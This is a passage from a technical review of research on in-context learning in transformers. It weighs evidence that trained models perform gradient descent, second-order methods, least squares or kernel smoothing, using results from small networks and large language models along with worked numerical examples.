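where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt. Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step small enough for the widest direction barely makes progress in the narrowest. The change to the inputs reduces this imbalance by shrinking the wide directions most. With 25 examples per prompt, a trained model had a γ of about 0.099. By the team's formula, that lowers the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of XXᵀ across all their tasks, a measure of the imbalance, from about 80 to about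 16.

A two-layer model that used the same weights twice matched GD++ almost perfectly, and averaging its weights with hand-built ones still gave a working model. A five-layer model with separate weights also matched closely after the team tuned a learning rate and a γ for every layer, but averaging the weights no longer worked. The theory is also weaker for models with several layers. Ahn and colleagues proved that weights implementing a generalised GD++ are a critical point of the training error, where its slope is zero, but such a point need not be a minimum. In their three-layer experiments, training did find weights with the predicted structure.

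Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that full transformers learn a method much faster than gradient descent. They trained 12-layer softmax transformers on Garg and colleagues' linear regression setup, then retrained the final read-out on each layer's vectors to get a prediction at every depth. For various known methods, they calculated how many steps would best reproduce each layer's errors.

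Their main candidate is an iterative form of Newton's method. Least squares needs the inverse of the matrix S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, since its solution is w = S⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Newton's method begins with a rough guess M at the inverse and repeats

M ← 2M − MSM

Each iteration of Newton's method squares the error in the guess, I − MS, where I is the identity matrix. Gradient descent multiplies its error by a constant factor in each direction. After six steps, gradient descent with a factor of 0.9 still has 53% of its error, while Newton's method with an initial error of 0.9 has about 0.1% left.

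Between layers 3 and 9, each layer improved the transformer's predictions by about as much as three Newton iterations, until the predictions converged to the least squares solution. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer's predictions grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

The best evidence against gradient descent comes from a harder version of the task, in which Fu and colleagues gave the inputs a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, and redrew the directions for every prompt. A layer with fixed step sizes for fixed directions helps little here, because the right step size for each direction changes from prompt to prompt. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer transformer still solved the task, with results close to those of 21 Newton iterations.

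The case for Newton's method in particular is less convincing. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but a 12-layer model built that way could run only four, far short of 21. The trained model must therefore work in some other way. BFGS, another second-order method (one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope), tracked the layers in much the same way. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

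Fu and colleagues therefore disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than the names of their methods suggest. Because GD++ changes the inputs at every layer, the highest power of the inputs in its calculation roughly triples with each layer, whereas in plain gradient descent it grows by a fixed amount. Fu and colleagues also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method and reaches second-order speed. In both accounts, the layers gradually correct for the shape of the input data, which is the main task in solving a least squares problem.

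### Least squares in closed form

A network might also calculate the least squares answer directly rather than step by step. Akyürek and colleagues made an early case for this in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022). If the outputs are noisy and w is normally distributed, the best possible predictor is ridge regression with a penalty that matches the noise. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Akyürek's team found that large enough transformers can learn to implement it. The team also showed that a transformer can carry out a Sherman–Morrison update, which corrects the inverse of a matrix when an example is added. The update requires a division, which layer normalisation can supply because it divides by a standard deviation.

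Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, looked for this use of layer normalisation in a very small trained model. The task is to fit a line to 50 noisy points with one-dimensional inputs. The least squares prediction at a query u has a simple formula:

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance between inputs and outputs. For the four pairs in the table above, x̄ = 2.5, ȳ = 6, C = 2.5 and V = 1.25, so the prediction at 50 is 6 + 2 × 47.5 = 101.

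Hagiwara's hand-built solution has two layers, two heads per layer and four numbers per token. The first layer subtracts the averages from the inputs and outputs. The second layer produces a vector (V, εC, −εC, −V) for each token, where ε is a very small number that depends on the token's input. The standard deviation of these four entries is almost exactly V/√2. Layer normalisation therefore divides εC by V, up to a constant, and the output weights scale the result back up.

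If a trained model does this, the standard deviation in its second layer should rise and fall with V. Hagiwara trained the model ten times and measured the correlation between the reciprocals of the two quantities. The correlation was above 0.9 in two runs and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the other eight. An earlier version of the experiment, in Hagiwara's *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), also had two runs above 0.9. The most accurate run in that version had a correlation of only 0.51, and Hagiwara concludes that other solutions probably exist.

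Small transformers seem to find the closed form occasionally. The training setup helped them, since the target was the least squares answer rather than the noisy output, and a penalty on the output weights encouraged a compact solution. Accuracy does not show which method a transformer uses, because the best run in the later experiment had an error of 0.000058, and four gradient steps with a well-chosen learning rate had an error of 0.000061.

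### Models trained to predict a sequence

The experiments so far used models trained specifically to learn from worked examples, whereas language models are trained to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest case, a hidden matrix determines how each vector leads to the next. Good prediction then requires estimating that matrix from the sequence so far, and least squares is the natural method. They hypothesised that training creates a procedure of this kind, which they call a mesa-optimiser.

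In full transformers with softmax, the first layer combined neighbouring vectors. This turns the sequence into a set of examples, with each vector as an input and the next one as its output. A linear probe, which is a linear model trained to read information from a network's internal vectors, could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position.

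When the team supplied the vectors already paired, a single layer of linear attention learned one gradient step almost exactly. Six-layer linear models were harder to interpret. Their weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each head, but the resulting formula did not correspond neatly to any known method, so the team used probes. As the theory predicted, the probes recovered two quantities more accurately with each layer: the next vector, and the current vector multiplied by the inverse matrix that least squares requires. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

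In the theoretical procedure, successive layers approximate the matrix inverse needed for least squares, and a single gradient step then gives the least squares answer. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a seven-layer softmax transformer fell in almost the same way as the error of seven steps of this procedure. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the procedure to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the transformer, which makes the agreement more informative.

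They also tested whether softmax matters by replacing one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. For vectors with enough dimensions, this made little difference except in the first layer, which needs softmax for copying. This result is hard to reconcile with a smoother that picks out the few most similar examples, because such a smoother needs sharply concentrated softmax weights. However, the replacement layers were trained on the same kind of sequences as the original model, so they might not match it on unfamiliar ones.

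A separate comparison with least squares shows why a smoother would do badly on this task. The smoother predicts the next vector by averaging the vectors that followed similar ones earlier in the sequence. As the team increased the number of dimensions and lengthened the sequences in proportion, the smoother's error grew, even with its bandwidth tuned for each size, while the error of least squares hardly changed. The comparison covers only the two algorithms, not a trained network, but it means a transformer that predicts well in many dimensions cannot be averaging raw vectors in this way.

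The most persuasive result may be how these sequence models handled ordinary regression problems, given without further training as prompts of alternating inputs and outputs. The models improved with more examples, but less than they should have, and their error rose briefly before it fell. The proposed mechanism explains this because its first layer pairs every vector with the next one. It correctly pairs x₁ with y₁, but it also pairs y₁ with x₂, as if the first output could predict the second input. A least squares fit to all the neighbouring pairs, including the false ones, had a similar error curve with the same early rise.

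### Whether language models do the same

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023), Dai and colleagues compared putting labelled examples in a language model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on them, which changes its weights by gradient descent. They reported that the two methods change the model's internal vectors in similar ways.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the same 1.3-billion-parameter models and found problems with how Dai and colleagues had measured similarity. One measure compared the directions in which the prompt and fine-tuning move each layer's attention output, but it rescaled the outputs to a common length before calculating the change. Deutch and colleagues showed that this makes unrelated changes look similar, since two random changes, if large enough, would score 0.25 on a scale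 where 1 means the same direction.

They corrected the measures and added a baseline that Dai and colleagues had left out, an untrained model. Such a model cannot learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. On the corrected measure of attention outputs, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 across five data sets, and the untrained model scored at least as high on four of them. Results on a second measure, of changes in the attention scores, are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The trained model scored higher on three of the five data sets, including one by a wide margin (0.31 against 0.05).

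Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the claim. In fine-tuning, the change to each layer depends on the layers after it, because the error is measured at the end of the network and passed backwards. When a model reads a prompt, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Deutch and colleagues devised a form of gradient descent that follows this order, and it resembled in-context learning more closely. The average similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues also argued in 2023 that real language models do not learn in context by gradient descent.

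None of this contradicts the results on small models, because "gradient descent" means different things in the two debates. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the gradient step adjusts a small linear rule that exists only in the network's internal vectors. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the language model's own weights, a far more complicated calculation. Deutch and colleagues draw this distinction and accept that a looser correspondence could still hold.

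Critics have also objected to extending the small-model results to language models. Von Oswald replied to one Alignment Forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, in a comment saying that his claim was limited to the simple problems his team had studied. The original paper was less careful about this limit. Although von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", they stated their main hypothesis for transformers trained on autoregressive tasks in general. They also conjectured that in-context learning in language models arises through similar mechanisms, so the critics were right to ask for evidence about those models.

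Such evidence is difficult to get with the methods that worked on small models. In those experiments, the researchers chose the task, knew the best predictor in advance, and could compare a handful of weight matrices with a hand-built solution. A prompt such as *maison*–*house*, *chat*–*cat* has no agreed set of inputs x, no known rule to fit, and no formula for the right answer. A language model could still contain a small fitting procedure for numerical prompts, where all three are available, but a match between in-context learning and fine-tuning of the whole model would not show that it does.

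## Where the two descriptions overlap and where their predictions differ

A layer of linear attention that takes one gradient step from zero predicts η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). This prediction is also a sum of the outputs yᵢ weighted by a kernel, the dot product, so evidence for one description is evidence for the other. The two descriptions make different predictions only if "kernel" means something more specific.

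### Gradient descent on a function

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, use a version of gradient descent that changes the predictions directly instead of the parameters of a rule. It starts with a function f that is zero everywhere, and each step replaces f(x) with

f(x) + r Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(xᵢ, x)

where r is a step size and K is a kernel. If f is too low at one of the examples, the step raises it there and at every input that K treats as similar.

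The kernel determines how far each correction spreads. With the linear kernel, K(xᵢ, x) = xᵢ·x, it spreads to inputs at any distance, and the procedure is identical to gradient descent on w. With a Gaussian kernel, the correction fades within a few bandwidths of the example. Cheng and colleagues proved that a transformer can take one step of this procedure per layer if its attention scores equal K.

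Softmax attention almost fits this pattern, with an exponential kernel and an extra factor of 1/Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x) in each step. On the first step, f is zero and the errors are simply the outputs, which gives

r Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x)

This is the Nadaraya–Watson formula multiplied by r. With r = 1, a kernel smoother is the first step of a softmax version of gradient descent. The second step smooths the errors left by the first and adds the result to the prediction, so the prediction may no longer be an average of the outputs.

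Without the division, adding layers brings the prediction closer to

Σᵢⱼ K(x, xᵢ) (G⁻¹)ᵢⱼ yⱼ

where G is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of examples. This predictor is a kernel machine rather than a smoother. Cheng and colleagues proved that it is the best possible predictor if the functions come from a Gaussian process with kernel K, meaning that the function's values are jointly normal and K gives the covariance between any two of them.

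Cheng and colleagues then trained small transformers with four types of attention on functions from three such processes. Among the three types other than softmax, the one whose scores matched the kernel behind the data had the lowest error. Softmax did better than the matching exponential attention with three layers and at least six examples in the prompt, but worse with five or more layers and six examples. They conjecture that softmax makes more progress per layer but gets less out of a small number of examples.

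In most of their runs, the trained weights approached the constructed ones, but in a few they levelled off some way short. As with GD++, the theory shows only that the constructed weights are a critical point of the training error, not that they are a minimum.

### One formula with two names

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, found a case in which the two accounts coincide completely. Their task is classification. Each prompt contains 100 points on a sphere, and a point's class depends on which of five hidden vectors is closest to it. The hidden vectors change from prompt to prompt. If yᵢ is a list with a 1 in the position of example i's class and zeros elsewhere, one layer of softmax attention can compute these scores for the five classes:

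c Σᵢ yᵢ exp(xᵢ·x/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·x/σ²)

A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the formula as one step of gradient descent in function space, with a Gaussian kernel and a learning rate that depends on the prompt. The rate is lower when many examples lie close to the query, because they make the sum in the denominator larger. But the formula is also a kernel smoother applied to the labels and multiplied by c. Both descriptions give the same function, so no experiment on such a layer could show that it takes a gradient step rather than smoothing.

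A trained layer made almost the same predictions as the formula with the best values of c and σ. The team then removed one feature at a time to find out why softmax did better than linear attention here. The adaptive learning rate helped little when the kernel's bandwidth was fixed at a poor value. A well-chosen bandwidth with a fixed learning rate gave essentially the same accuracy as the full softmax layer, although the probabilities were less confident. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from learning a good bandwidth, which is central to the smoothing account.

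Some of the trained layers instead attended most to the examples farthest from the query and counted those examples' labels against the answer. Their attention weights are still positive and sum to one, but these layers reach an answer by ruling out the labels of dissimilar examples.

### Wide and narrow senses of "kernel"

Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, stretch the idea of a kernel much further. They write a kernel predictor as Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ and list the kernels that suit several families of functions. The list includes the Gaussian smoother, but also least squares, with the kernel

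K(x, xᵢ) = x·(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

where the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt. This is correct, since multiplying each kernel value by its output and adding them up gives the usual least squares prediction.

*Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) reaches the same formula by removing the softmax from attention and replacing the product of the query and key matrices with (XᵀX)⁻¹. The inverse transforms the inputs so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread, and a plain dot product then measures similarity. Without the inverse, the dot product would double-count information shared by highly correlated coordinates.

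The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ in the least-squares solution depends on every input in the prompt, whereas an ordinary kernel depends only on the two inputs it compares. An attention head's fixed matrices therefore cannot supply the inverse. Zuo and colleagues point out that linear attention in effect replaces it with the identity matrix, and they contrast linear attention with MesaNet, a type of layer that computes the exact ridge regression solution. A standard transformer that matches least squares on prompts with different covariances must combine several layers to get the effect of the inverse.

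Conversely, a kernel smoother is a kind of least squares fit, because its weighted average is the constant θ that minimises Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − θ)². Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, use this to describe many types of sequence layer as regressions on the context. In their framework, layers differ in how they weight the examples, which functions they can fit and how they compute the fit. Softmax attention fits a constant and gives nearby examples the most weight, while ordinary least squares fits a line and weights all examples equally.

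The word "kernel" has two senses here. In the **wide sense**, a kernel is any weighting of the outputs, and the weights may depend on the whole context. Smoothers, least squares, ridge regression and any number of gradient steps from zero on a squared error all qualify. If the weights depend only on the inputs, the wide sense implies that multiplying the outputs by ten multiplies the prediction by ten, but this is also true of least squares. If the weights may also depend on the outputs, almost any predictor qualifies, so the description predicts nothing.

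In the narrow sense, a kernel's weights fall with distance from the query, are never negative, and sum to one. Ordinary smoothers use kernels in this sense, and it is the only sense that leads to different predictions from least squares. The important differences are that least squares weights can be negative and do not fade with distance. Goulet Coulombe notes that the sum does not distinguish the two, because least squares weights also sum to one if the fitted line has an intercept.

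### What attention scores can show

Shen and colleagues also looked at which kernel a trained transformer's attention resembles. Each prompt had 16 examples with five-dimensional inputs, but the outputs depended on only two directions in that space, which were the same for every task. One network learned linear functions of those two directions, and a second learned random polynomials. For 5,000 prompts per network, the team measured the correlation between the attention scores in the last layer and four kernels:

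| Kernel | Linear tasks | Polynomial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, two relevant directions | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian, all five directions | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Least squares, two relevant directions | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Least squares, all five directions | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The experiment gives good evidence that training found the relevant directions, since the kernels restricted to them correlate much better with the scores in both columns, but it does little to distinguish smoothing from least squares. On the linear tasks, the correlations for the two restricted kernels differ by 0.02, while the standard deviation between prompts is about 0.25. The Gaussian kernel even correlated positively with the scores in 4,737 prompts, against 4,563 for the other. Shen and colleagues attribute the near tie to both kernels capturing the same directions.

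The higher correlation with the Gaussian in the polynomial column may partly reflect a difference in architecture. The network for linear tasks used linear attention throughout, while the one for polynomials had softmax in its last layer. Softmax makes scores positive and peaked whatever the task.

The linear column also weakens some earlier evidence. The scores of a network with no softmax, trained on linear functions, correlated at 0.64 with a Gaussian kernel. In the 2025 experiments on functions over a sphere, the correlation was 0.69 for prompts of the same length. A correlation of this size therefore does not show that a network is smoothing. Comparing the network's predictions with those of each candidate would be a better test.

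### A worked example

Suppose the context follows y = 2x at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the outputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the query is x = 10. A Gaussian smoother with a bandwidth of 1 puts 99.85% of its weight on the last example and predicts about 8. Least squares predicts 20. When fitted with an intercept, it weights the four outputs by −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5. These weights sum to one, but the two negative ones allow the prediction to far exceed the largest output.

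One gradient step from zero gives a slope of η Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ = 60η. With a learning rate of 1/30, the slope is 2 and the prediction is again 20. The step gives the correct slope only because the learning rate is the reciprocal of Σᵢ xᵢ², which is 30 here. If the context inputs double to 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the outputs still follow y = 2x, that sum becomes 120 and the same step gives a slope of 8, while least squares still gives the correct slope of 2. More gradient steps at this rate increase the error, with slopes of −16 and then 56.

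A fourth candidate is the training-task average, which averages over the tasks seen in training and weights each by how well it fits the context. Suppose the training tasks were lines through the origin with slopes of −1, 0.5 and 1, and the assumed noise has a variance of 1. The weight on slope s is then proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − s xᵢ)²/2)

A slope of 1 fits the context poorly, but the other training slopes fit even worse, so it gets almost all the weight and the prediction at x = 10 is about 10. Like a kernel smoother, this predictor computes an average with positive weights that sum to one, but it averages the predictions of training tasks instead of the outputs in the prompt. At x = 10, its prediction always stays between −10 and 10, whatever the examples are.

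The table shows how the four predictions for x = 10 respond to two changes in the context:

| Predictor | Original context | Outputs multiplied by ten | Inputs doubled, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoother, bandwidth 1 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| Least squares | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| One gradient step, rate 1/30 | 20 | 200 | 80 |
| Training-task average | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first three predictors are scale equivariant, so multiplying the outputs by ten multiplies their predictions by ten. The training-task average stays at 10 because its training set has no slopes near 20.

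The same context also shows that knowing a model runs gradient descent is not enough to predict how it extrapolates. Suppose we run gradient descent in function space until it fits all four examples perfectly. With a linear kernel and a small enough step size, the prediction at 10 is 20. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, it is practically zero, because the kernel is almost zero between 10 and every example. If each step also divides by the sum of the kernel values, as softmax does, the prediction is 8 after the first step, 9 after the second and about 10.8 at the end. All three procedures are forms of gradient descent and fit every example in the prompt, but only the one with the linear kernel continues the line.

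### Choosing a test

A query far from the examples distinguishes least squares from a smoother, but not from every local method. Locally weighted regression, the line fit that statisticians use to correct boundary bias, also predicts 20 in the worked example. Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, extend this method by fitting a separate linear model for each query, learning from the outputs which examples count as similar, and blending the result with a single model fitted to all the data. The blend predicted better than the single model on 11 of 12 real data sets. A transformer could also give similar examples more weight when fitting, so a correct answer at x = 10 rules out plain averaging but does not show that the model fits one rule to the whole prompt.

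Changing an example far from the query can distinguish these possibilities. If the first output in the worked example is 5 instead of 2, the prediction from least squares with an intercept drops from 20 to 14. The locally weighted line still predicts 20 and the smoother still predicts 8, because both give almost no weight to the example at x = 1.

Some tests favour the smoother. Zuo and colleagues proved that if the true function is not linear, the error of a straight-line fit does not go to zero as examples are added, whereas a smoother's does if its bandwidth shrinks at the right rate. For example, given y = x² at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and a query at 0, a least-squares line predicts 2, while a smoother with a bandwidth of 0.5 predicts about 0.2, closer to the true value of 0. A model that passes this test might still fit a rule by least squares if its earlier layers turn x into features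 such as x².

Doubling the inputs is the simplest change in covariance, but correlated inputs cause the same problem. If each input in the worked example appears twice, as (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, a gradient step at the same rate predicts 40 for the query (10, 10), because it counts the repeated information twice. Least squares still predicts 20. Proofs that transformers can imitate least squares do not always cover such changes. For instance, Shen and colleagues' guarantee for a two-layer linear transformer requires the covariance of the examples in the prompt to be close to that of the distribution they come from.

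In all of these tests, the predicted value is more informative than the size of the error. A transformer that predicts 8 at x = 10 matches a smoother's prediction. A prediction of 3 or 900 also fails to continue the line, but it doesn't support the smoothing account, and the cause may be that the network's layers handle unfamiliar numbers badly. A correct prediction is easier to interpret, provided the training data did not already contain the task.

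The last row of the table below uses a query close to the examples, so it tests only whether the predictor can handle an unfamiliar task. "Least squares" assumes that the true rule is linear and the outputs have no noise.

| Test | Kernel smoother (narrow sense) | One gradient step, fixed rate | Least squares | Training-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query far from the context | Stays close to the nearest example's output | Continues the line if the rate suits the context | Continues the line | Continues the line of the best-fitting training task |
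| Context outputs multiplied by ten | Prediction grows tenfold | Prediction grows tenfold | Prediction grows tenfold | Prediction stays within the range of the training tasks' predictions |
| Input covariance changed, same rule | Changes only through which examples are near the query | Slope becomes too steep or too shallow | No change | Little change if one training task clearly fits best |
| New task, query near the context | Roughly correct | Correct if the rate suits the context | Correct | Follows the closest training task, so usually wrong |

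## What language models do with examples in a prompt

Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task. Researchers have mostly compared large pre-trained models with kernel methods, apart from the disputed comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning. The results of the kernel comparisons seem to favour the smoothing account, but many of them would look much the same if the models fitted a rule.

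### Bayesian inference as kernel regression

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proved that an ideal learner's predictions approach a weighted average of the labels in the prompt. The learner uses Bayesian inference, starting from the mix of tasks in its training text and updating the probability of each task as it reads the examples. The theorem assumes a simple model of text in which a hidden state changes at random from word to word and determines which words are likely, and each task has its own starting state.

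For an input text x, let t(x) be a list of numbers that describes how reading x changes the probabilities of the hidden states. The kernel is

K(x, xᵢ) = t(x)·Σ⁻¹t(xᵢ)

where Σ is the covariance of these lists over the training text. The proof has three steps:

1. In this model of text, the probability of each label after reading x is a linear function of t(x).
2. Averaging t(xᵢ) over many examples, weighted by K(x, xᵢ), gives back t(x), because Σ⁻¹ cancels the covariance of the examples. The same weighted average of the labels therefore approaches the correct probabilities for x.
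3. With enough examples, the Bayesian learner becomes almost certain which task it faces, so its predictions approach the same probabilities.

The gap between the two predictions has one part that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and another that stays the same as examples are added. The second part is larger when the task's text differs more from the training text, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest on unfamiliar tasks.

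Despite the name, this is not kernel smoothing in the narrow sense, because the weights can be negative. The cancellation in step 2 is the same one that makes least squares work. The theorem is often cited for the kernel account, but the formula in its proof, (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ t(xᵢ)·Σ⁻¹t(x), is one preconditioned gradient step from zero on the features t(x). When the number of examples is large, the best linear attention layer in Ahn and colleagues' analysis takes the same step.

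The theorem is also about an ideal learner rather than a transformer, but Han and colleagues give a plausible reason why a transformer might use such an average. Tracking the hidden state exactly takes a series of matrix multiplications that gets longer with every example, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A weighted average needs only one attention layer if earlier layers have computed something like t(x).

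### Reading a vote from one attention head

The team looked for such an average in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. The main task was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers. For each head, the team weighted each example's label by the head's largest attention weight within that example, then chose the label with the highest total. The best head, in layer 17, gave the same answer as GPT-J in 89.2% of cases.

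Choosing the best of 448 heads inflates the agreement figure, but not by enough to explain it. If every head guessed at random on several hundred sentences, the best one would probably match GPT-J less than 60% of the time. A more serious problem is that GPT-J and the head would often agree just because both are usually right. GPT-J labelled 89.6% of sentences correctly and the head's vote 86.4%, and two classifiers with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 79% of the time. The observed agreement is about ten points higher, and some of that difference may come from sentences that are hard for any method.

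The match was weaker on five other data sets, where agreement ranged from 63% to 84% with the best head for each and from 62% to 74% with a single head for every task. The results for MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, also contain an error somewhere. The selected head reportedly agreed with GPT-J 62.8% of the time and with the correct answer 97.4% of the time, while GPT-J was right only 38.3% of the time. If all three figures describe the same test items, the head and GPT-J could have agreed on at most about 41% of them.

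Han and colleagues also weighted the labels by the reviews' similarity according to two ordinary sentence encoders. These votes were right only 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 79% for votes weighted by GPT-J's best attention head. So the useful measure of similarity comes from GPT-J's earlier layers, and the vote itself may be a small part of the computation.

Suppose the network has determined by layer 17 that the new review is favourable. A head that attends to the labels of other favourable reviews will then produce a vote for "positive", whatever procedure the earlier layers used. The team's measurements fit this possibility. The heads that matched GPT-J best tended to attend to examples for which GPT-J, given each text alone, predicted similar next words, though the correlations were low.

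*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads in the middle layers of language models that mostly attend to the last item of each example, much as GPT-J's do. The output of these heads represents the task as a whole, so they may be working out what to do with the query rather than taking a vote among the labels. The prediction method can also depend on the number of heads. According to *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), a single softmax head trained on linear regression learns a kernel smoother, while several heads trained together learn a gradient descent predictor.

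The kernel account does explain why language models often do better when the examples resemble the query, since choosing such examples has the same effect as narrowing the bandwidth. But Han and colleagues list two findings that it does not explain:

- **Order.** A language model's accuracy can depend on the order of its examples. Kernel regression gives the same answer in any order.
- **Random labels.** Language models can still do well when the labels in the prompt are random. A weighted vote on random labels would be a guess.

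Models may also rely on other cues in the text. This is likely for film reviews, which are as familiar to a language model as French vocabulary, so the examples may only show it the format of the answer. The 2025 version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*.

### Predicting numbers

Numerical prompts make a better test, as they did for small networks. In *Density Estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave language models lists of up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn from a fixed distribution, with no instructions. A model's probabilities for the next two digits give its estimate of that distribution over the 100 possible numbers. The team extracted this estimate at each list length and tracked its movement from nearly uniform towards the true distribution.

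The equivalent of a kernel smoother for this task is kernel density estimation. It places a small bump on each of the n numbers seen so far and adds the bumps up:

p(x) = (1/nh) Σᵢ K((x − Xᵢ)/h)

Here K is the shape of the bump and h is its width, called the bandwidth. The standard choice is a Gaussian bump whose width shrinks as n^(−1/5), so after 200 numbers it is still 35% of its original width.

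The estimates from Llama-2, Gemma and Mistral models all approached the truth in similar ways, but differently from the standard estimator. The team therefore fitted a more flexible kernel with an adjustable width h and shape s. The kernel is exponential at s = 1 and Gaussian at s = 2, and lower values of s give it a sharper peak and longer tails. At each length of the list, they chose the h and s that best matched the model's estimate.

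The fitted kernel reproduced the models' paths closely, though not exactly. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 on a narrow normal distribution, the kernel's width shrank much faster than in the standard method as the prompt grew, and the shape parameter s rose from about 0.1 to about 1. At s = 0.1 the kernel is a spike with very long tails, so after only a few numbers Llama-2 seems to have assigned high probability to near-exact repeats and spread the rest widely.

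This fit is informative because each estimate has 99 free values and the kernel has only two parameters. The same kernel also failed to imitate a Bayesian histogram, which counts how often each number has appeared, starting each count at one. However, the team refitted both parameters at each length, giving up to 400 fitted values over 200 numbers. They had no rule for predicting those values from the data, so the result describes the models' estimates but does not show how the models compute them.

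Liu and colleagues' second argument for smoothing is that the models' intermediate estimates stay close to normal distributions, a shape that adding up bumps tends to produce. But they also point out that normal distributions are probably common in the training data. A model that had learned a bias toward them would show the same tendency without smoothing. All the models in the study date from 2023 or 2024 and are weak by current standards.

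Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on predicting an output from an input. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes with four known kernels. Two kernels produce very smooth functions, and two produce functions so rough that they have no slope anywhere. Each pair has one kernel with a long length scale and one with a short length scale, where outputs become unrelated over a short distance. Each prompt contained up to 49 noisy examples and a query, all with inputs between 0 and 29.

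The main models were Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On functions of one variable, their errors were well below those expected from copying the nearest example's output. As the number of examples grew, these errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression, which is the best possible method if its kernel is correct. The two larger models did about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

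Copying the nearest example turns out to be a low standard. According to the paper, the functions and the noise have the same variance, 0.001, which implies these average absolute errors:

| Method | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Knowing the function exactly | 0.025 |
| Always answering zero, the functions' average | 0.036 |
| Copying an example extremely close to the query | 0.036 |
| Copying an example unrelated to the query | 0.050 |

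Copying the nearest example does badly because it adds that example's noise to the noise in the query's own output. A smoother that averages several nearby examples would remove much of the extra noise and could easily do better. Akata and colleagues suggest that the models do not simply derive predictions from the examples they have seen. However, the comparison rules out only copying, so the models could still be averaging.

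Coming close to the accuracy of Gaussian process regression is harder, but it doesn't show which method the model uses either. Gaussian process regression is a kernel machine and can use negative weights, but a smoother with a well-chosen bandwidth may come close to it when the examples are dense and noisy. Gaussian process regression also seems to be an imperfect reference. On functions with short length scales, Qwen-3 had lower errors than the reference after a few examples, which should not happen on average if the reference is optimal.

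Akata and colleagues found no noticeable increase in error with up to four input variables and considered this particularly impressive. But 49 random points are sparse in four dimensions, where the nearest one is typically about 7 units from the query. With the smooth kernel as printed in the paper and a length scale of 8, outputs at points that far apart have a correlation of only about 0.05, so no method could do much better than answering zero. A low error in four dimensions is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability.

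To test what kinds of functions the models are biased toward, the team also calculated how probable each prediction would be under Gaussian process regression with various kernels. For functions of one variable, the predictions were most probable under the roughest kernel and least probable under the smoothest.

The researchers acknowledge that this measure is biased toward rough kernels. A rough kernel allows a wider range of outputs, so it penalizes inaccurate predictions less. When they scored the predictions of Gaussian processes instead of language models, those made with a smooth kernel on smooth functions also came out as more probable under the roughest kernel. Correcting for the bias made smooth kernels a better match for Qwen-3 in some cases, and with three or four input variables the smoothest kernel matched best even without a correction. After the correction, the language models'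 predictions still fit kernels with short length scales better, which is better evidence that the models rely mainly on nearby examples.

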